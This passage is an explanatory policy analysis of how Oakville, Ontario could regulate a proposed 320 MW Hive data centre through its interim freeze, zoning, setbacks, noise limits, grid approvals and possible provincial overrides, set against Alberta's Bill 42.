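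An extension could run as late as 11 August 2028, though council could choose a shorter one, such as six months to cover a modest delay in the study. A vote to extend would also open a new appeal period. Nobody appealed in 2026, but by mid-2027 Hive might have finished its grid studies and found a tenant, which would give it more to lose. If anyone appealed, the town would have to show the Ontario Land Tribunal that staff had used the first year well, and regular progress reports would help it do so.

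Council's remaining choice is to amend the zoning by-law, and probably the official plan too. Zoning has to conform to the official plan, and a policy there explaining why large data centres need special treatment would help the town defend the zoning on appeal. If council passed the zoning in time and somebody appealed, the freeze would continue until the Tribunal decided.

The freeze does not prevent Hive from filing an application before the town finishes its planning review, and Hive has a reason to do so. Ontario's planning tribunals usually judge an application by the policies in force on the day the developer filed it, a practice known as the Clergy principle after a 1990s case from Mississauga. The practice has exceptions, but if Hive filed in spring 2027, it could argue that the town's new policies should not apply to its application.

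### What permanent rules could look like

The town would first need to define a data centre. Lacombe County, in central Alberta, defines a "Data Processing Centre" in its land use by-law, and the definition begins with "a building, dedicated space within a building", according to the county's *Data Centre & Natural Gas Power Generation Projects FAQs*. Wording that broad could cover an office's server room. Oakville could avoid this by exempting computers that serve only the main business in the same building.

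Oakville would then have to decide which data centres council should vote on. Council votes on a rezoning but not on a site plan, so the town could permit small data centres on industrial land and require a rezoning for large ones.

Oakville could set a size threshold of 10 MW, the same level as Mississauga's freeze. Alberta's government intends to apply the data centre rules in Bill 42, which the legislature passed on 1 December 2026, at 10 MW and above. Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026) reports that Heather Sweet, the opposition's agriculture critic, questioned whether the law would protect other customers from higher electricity costs if developers build several smaller projects. Oakville could reduce that problem by counting all the data centres on one site together. It could also measure the size of the grid connection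 rather than the computers' current demand, because an owner can replace the computers at any time.

The table compares rules already in force in Ontario with those Alberta plans to make.

| Subject | Possible starting point | Status | Effect on a 320 MW project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 MW | Used in Mississauga's freeze; intended in Alberta | Large-project rules would apply |
| Distance from homes | 600 metres | Awaiting regulations in Alberta | About 2 square kilometres without homes |
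| Noise | 40 to 60 decibels, or background noise if louder | Ontario guideline | Quieter or enclosed fans, or a large distance |
| Cooling water | Close to zero | Awaiting a standard in Alberta | A closed loop should comply after its first fill |
| Generator exhaust | 300 kg of fine particles a year | Oakville by-law since 2010 | Town approval needed above that amount |

Alberta's 600-metre distance would be hard to apply in Oakville. The Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026) describes it as the distance to the nearest home. For a square 25-acre site like Hive's, the site and the 600 metres around it would cover about 2 square kilometres, nearly 20 times the area of the site alone. A growing town may have few sites on its employment land that far from homes, and an owner could argue to the Tribunal that the rule amounts to a ban. Before choosing a distance, staff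 could map the sites that would qualify at 150, 300 and 600 metres.

Controlling noise through distance alone also takes a lot of land. If a bank of fans produced 65 decibels at 50 metres, the level at 600 metres would still be about 43 decibels, above Ontario's strictest limit of 40. Meeting that limit would require a distance of almost 900 metres, or about 280 metres if an enclosure cut the noise by 10 decibels. A modest minimum distance combined with a decibel limit at the nearest home would therefore protect residents better than a large minimum distance alone, and leave developers more sites to choose from.

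Zoning works well for setting distances but poorly for controlling how loudly a machine runs on a given night. For that, the town could use its noise by-law and the environment ministry's permits. If the official plan provides for it, the town could also attach a holding symbol to the zoning under section 36 of the Planning Act. The symbol blocks a use until the owner meets stated conditions, such as completing a noise study and proving that the utilities have capacity.

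Alberta's planned cooling standard would suit Oakville, since Hive has already promised a closed-loop system with no water use. Adopting the standard would make that promise binding on Hive and any later owner. Alberta also wants operators to make their excess heat available to greenhouses, industry or homes. Oakville's employment areas should have more potential customers for heat than farmland does. But if homes had to be 600 metres away, the operator would need longer pipes to reach them.

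The town could limit routine tests of backup generators to weekday working hours and require particle filters. It could also cap the number of generators that run at once, since a large site might have more than 80.

### A 320 MW project through both approvals

A project like Hive's needs permission from the town to build and from the province to connect to the grid. A developer can pursue both at once.

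On the town's side, Hive would have to:

1. Check the zoning. The freeze prohibits a new data centre on the land it covers until 11 August 2027. After that, the answer depends on what council has done.
2. Apply for a rezoning if the zoning does not permit the project. Council can refuse, but Hive can then appeal to the Tribunal, which can approve the project anyway.
3. Get site plan approval from staff, who can require changes to the layout but cannot refuse a use that the zoning permits.
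4. Get a building permit. Under Ontario's Building Code Act, the town's chief building official must issue one if the plans meet the building code and other applicable law, which includes zoning. The official cannot issue one for a building that the zoning prohibits.

To connect to the grid, the project would have to pass the IESO and Hydro One studies. At 320 MW, it would also need approval from energy minister Stephen Lecce under the final playbook's criteria. Once the necessary rules are in force, he could refuse the connection because he found the jobs, data security or community benefits too weak, even if the grid had enough capacity.

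| | The minister approves the connection | The minister refuses the connection |
|---|---|---|
| **The zoning permits the project** | Hive can build and connect once it has its other permits and agreements | Hive can build but would have to supply its own power |
| **The zoning prohibits the project** | Hive could get power but cannot build on the site | Hive can neither build nor connect |

Grid approval is not enough to start construction because it only determines whether a utility may supply the building. It does not change the zoning, and the chief building official cannot accept it in place of zoning approval. However, Hive could use the minister's approval at the Tribunal as evidence that Ontario wanted the project, and the town's opposition could weaken Hive's case with the minister.

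Lecce could also approve the connection on condition that Hive obtains the zoning by a certain date, if the legislature gives him the power to attach conditions. Without a deadline, Hive could keep 320 MW of grid capacity from other developers for a site where it might never be allowed to build.

If Hive supplied its own power with a gas plant of several hundred megawatts, the plant would need its own environmental permits, have to comply with the town's zoning, and have to share 25 acres with the data centre. Oakville previously spent two years fighting a 900 MW gas plant.

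The freeze also makes Hive's planned 2027 opening even less likely. If the company could not start construction until 11 August, it would have less than five months to build and equip the facility before the end of the year.

### Whether the playbook's criteria apply to Hive

Hive has not published the date of its connection request. The criteria probably apply, because its subsidiary's first reported land purchase came seven months after the 3 June 2025 cut-off.

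There could still have been an earlier request, since developers sometimes ask a utility about capacity before they buy land, and a previous owner could have filed a request that Hive took over. An earlier request would fit Hive's statement that the site benefits from a "320 MW power allocation". But an informal inquiry might not count as a request under the law, and it is unclear whether a buyer that changed the project could keep the earlier date. The utility's record of the request would settle the matter. Even if Hive were exempt from the criteria, it would still need the engineering studies and a connection agreement.

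### How the province could override the town

Ontario has two main ways to allow a data centre that Oakville's zoning prohibits. One is a minister's zoning order, which Mississauga's solicitor warned could override an interim control by-law. Under section 47 of the Planning Act, the municipal affairs minister can issue one for any land in the province without a hearing, and nobody can appeal it to the Tribunal. An order could end the freeze only on Hive's site.

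Hive would still need a building permit and a grid connection. Halton Region would still run the water and sewer systems.

The other way is the Special Economic Zones Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Cabinet can designate a zone by regulation, then exempt chosen companies or projects in it from provincial laws and municipal by-laws. This power is broader than a zoning order because it could also cover rules such as Oakville's noise and air quality by-laws. But it takes more steps, because the province must designate the zone and choose the company or project before granting the exemption.

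Premier Doug Ford said in November that unwanted data centres should move elsewhere, which suggests that he does not plan to use either power for Hive. The playbook also leaves zoning to municipalities. Neither position is legally binding, and the province has not always treated similar disputes the same way. In 2010 it overrode King Township's planning rules for a gas plant but chose not to do the same in Oakville.

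An override would also weaken the province's own process. In its playbook, the province asks developers to seek local support, but they would have less reason to do so if they expected it to issue a zoning order when a council refused.

### Alberta's Bill 42

Alberta has chosen to move much of the decision-making on data centres to a provincial regulator. The Environmental Law Centre's *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required* explains that, before Bill 42, municipalities handled many aspects of data centres through their ordinary permits. According to the Government of Alberta, they reviewed matters such as site design, setbacks, traffic and lighting. The Alberta Utilities Commission, which regulates the province's utilities, approved power plants, transmission lines and grid connections. Lacombe County says the commission had to consider municipal planning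 and land use in those approvals.

Bill 42 will make the commission the main regulator of large data centres themselves. The commission would hold them to the same noise and light standards as power plants, technology minister Nate Glubish said in BNN Bloomberg's *Province says new data centre policies will address Albertans’ concern* (2026). The government introduced the bill on 18 November and passed it 13 days later, but the data centre provisions do not take effect until the government proclaims them. The 10 MW threshold and the 600-metre distance also depend on regulations it has not yet made.

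Alberta's new bill "shifts authority over data centre approvals from municipalities to the province", according to MacPherson (2026) in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*. She also found that it leaves out almost all of the specific protections that provincial leaders had promised. The government can still add these protections by regulation, but it could later weaken them without returning to the legislature.

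Alberta's Municipal Government Act could make the shift larger, because a commission approval already prevails over a municipality's land use by-law under the Act. If the commission's approvals of data centres have the same status, a council could not use zoning to stop a project that the commission had approved.

Municipalities could still seek a different setback through the commission where local plans support it, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large data centres* (2026). The day before the government introduced the bill, Calgary's council voted to work on its own land use rules and a possible pause on new applications. The province may now have made some of those decisions for the city.

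The government defends the change partly by citing Olds, a town north of Calgary where a developer proposed a 1.4-gigawatt data centre with its own gas-fired power. Residents objected, and the commission rejected the application. Glubish said that under the new rules such towns "don't have to wait for months and months and months" for a decision. Olds mayor Dan Daley said the measures "appear to strike a reasonable balance".

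Olds would have had an answer sooner under a fixed-distance rule, but the commission stopped the project without such a rule. The rule would help residents most where the regulator might otherwise approve a project. It would be less useful to a council that objects to a site for another reason, such as the loss of employment land. In Ontario, Oakville can still address that kind of objection through its own zoning.
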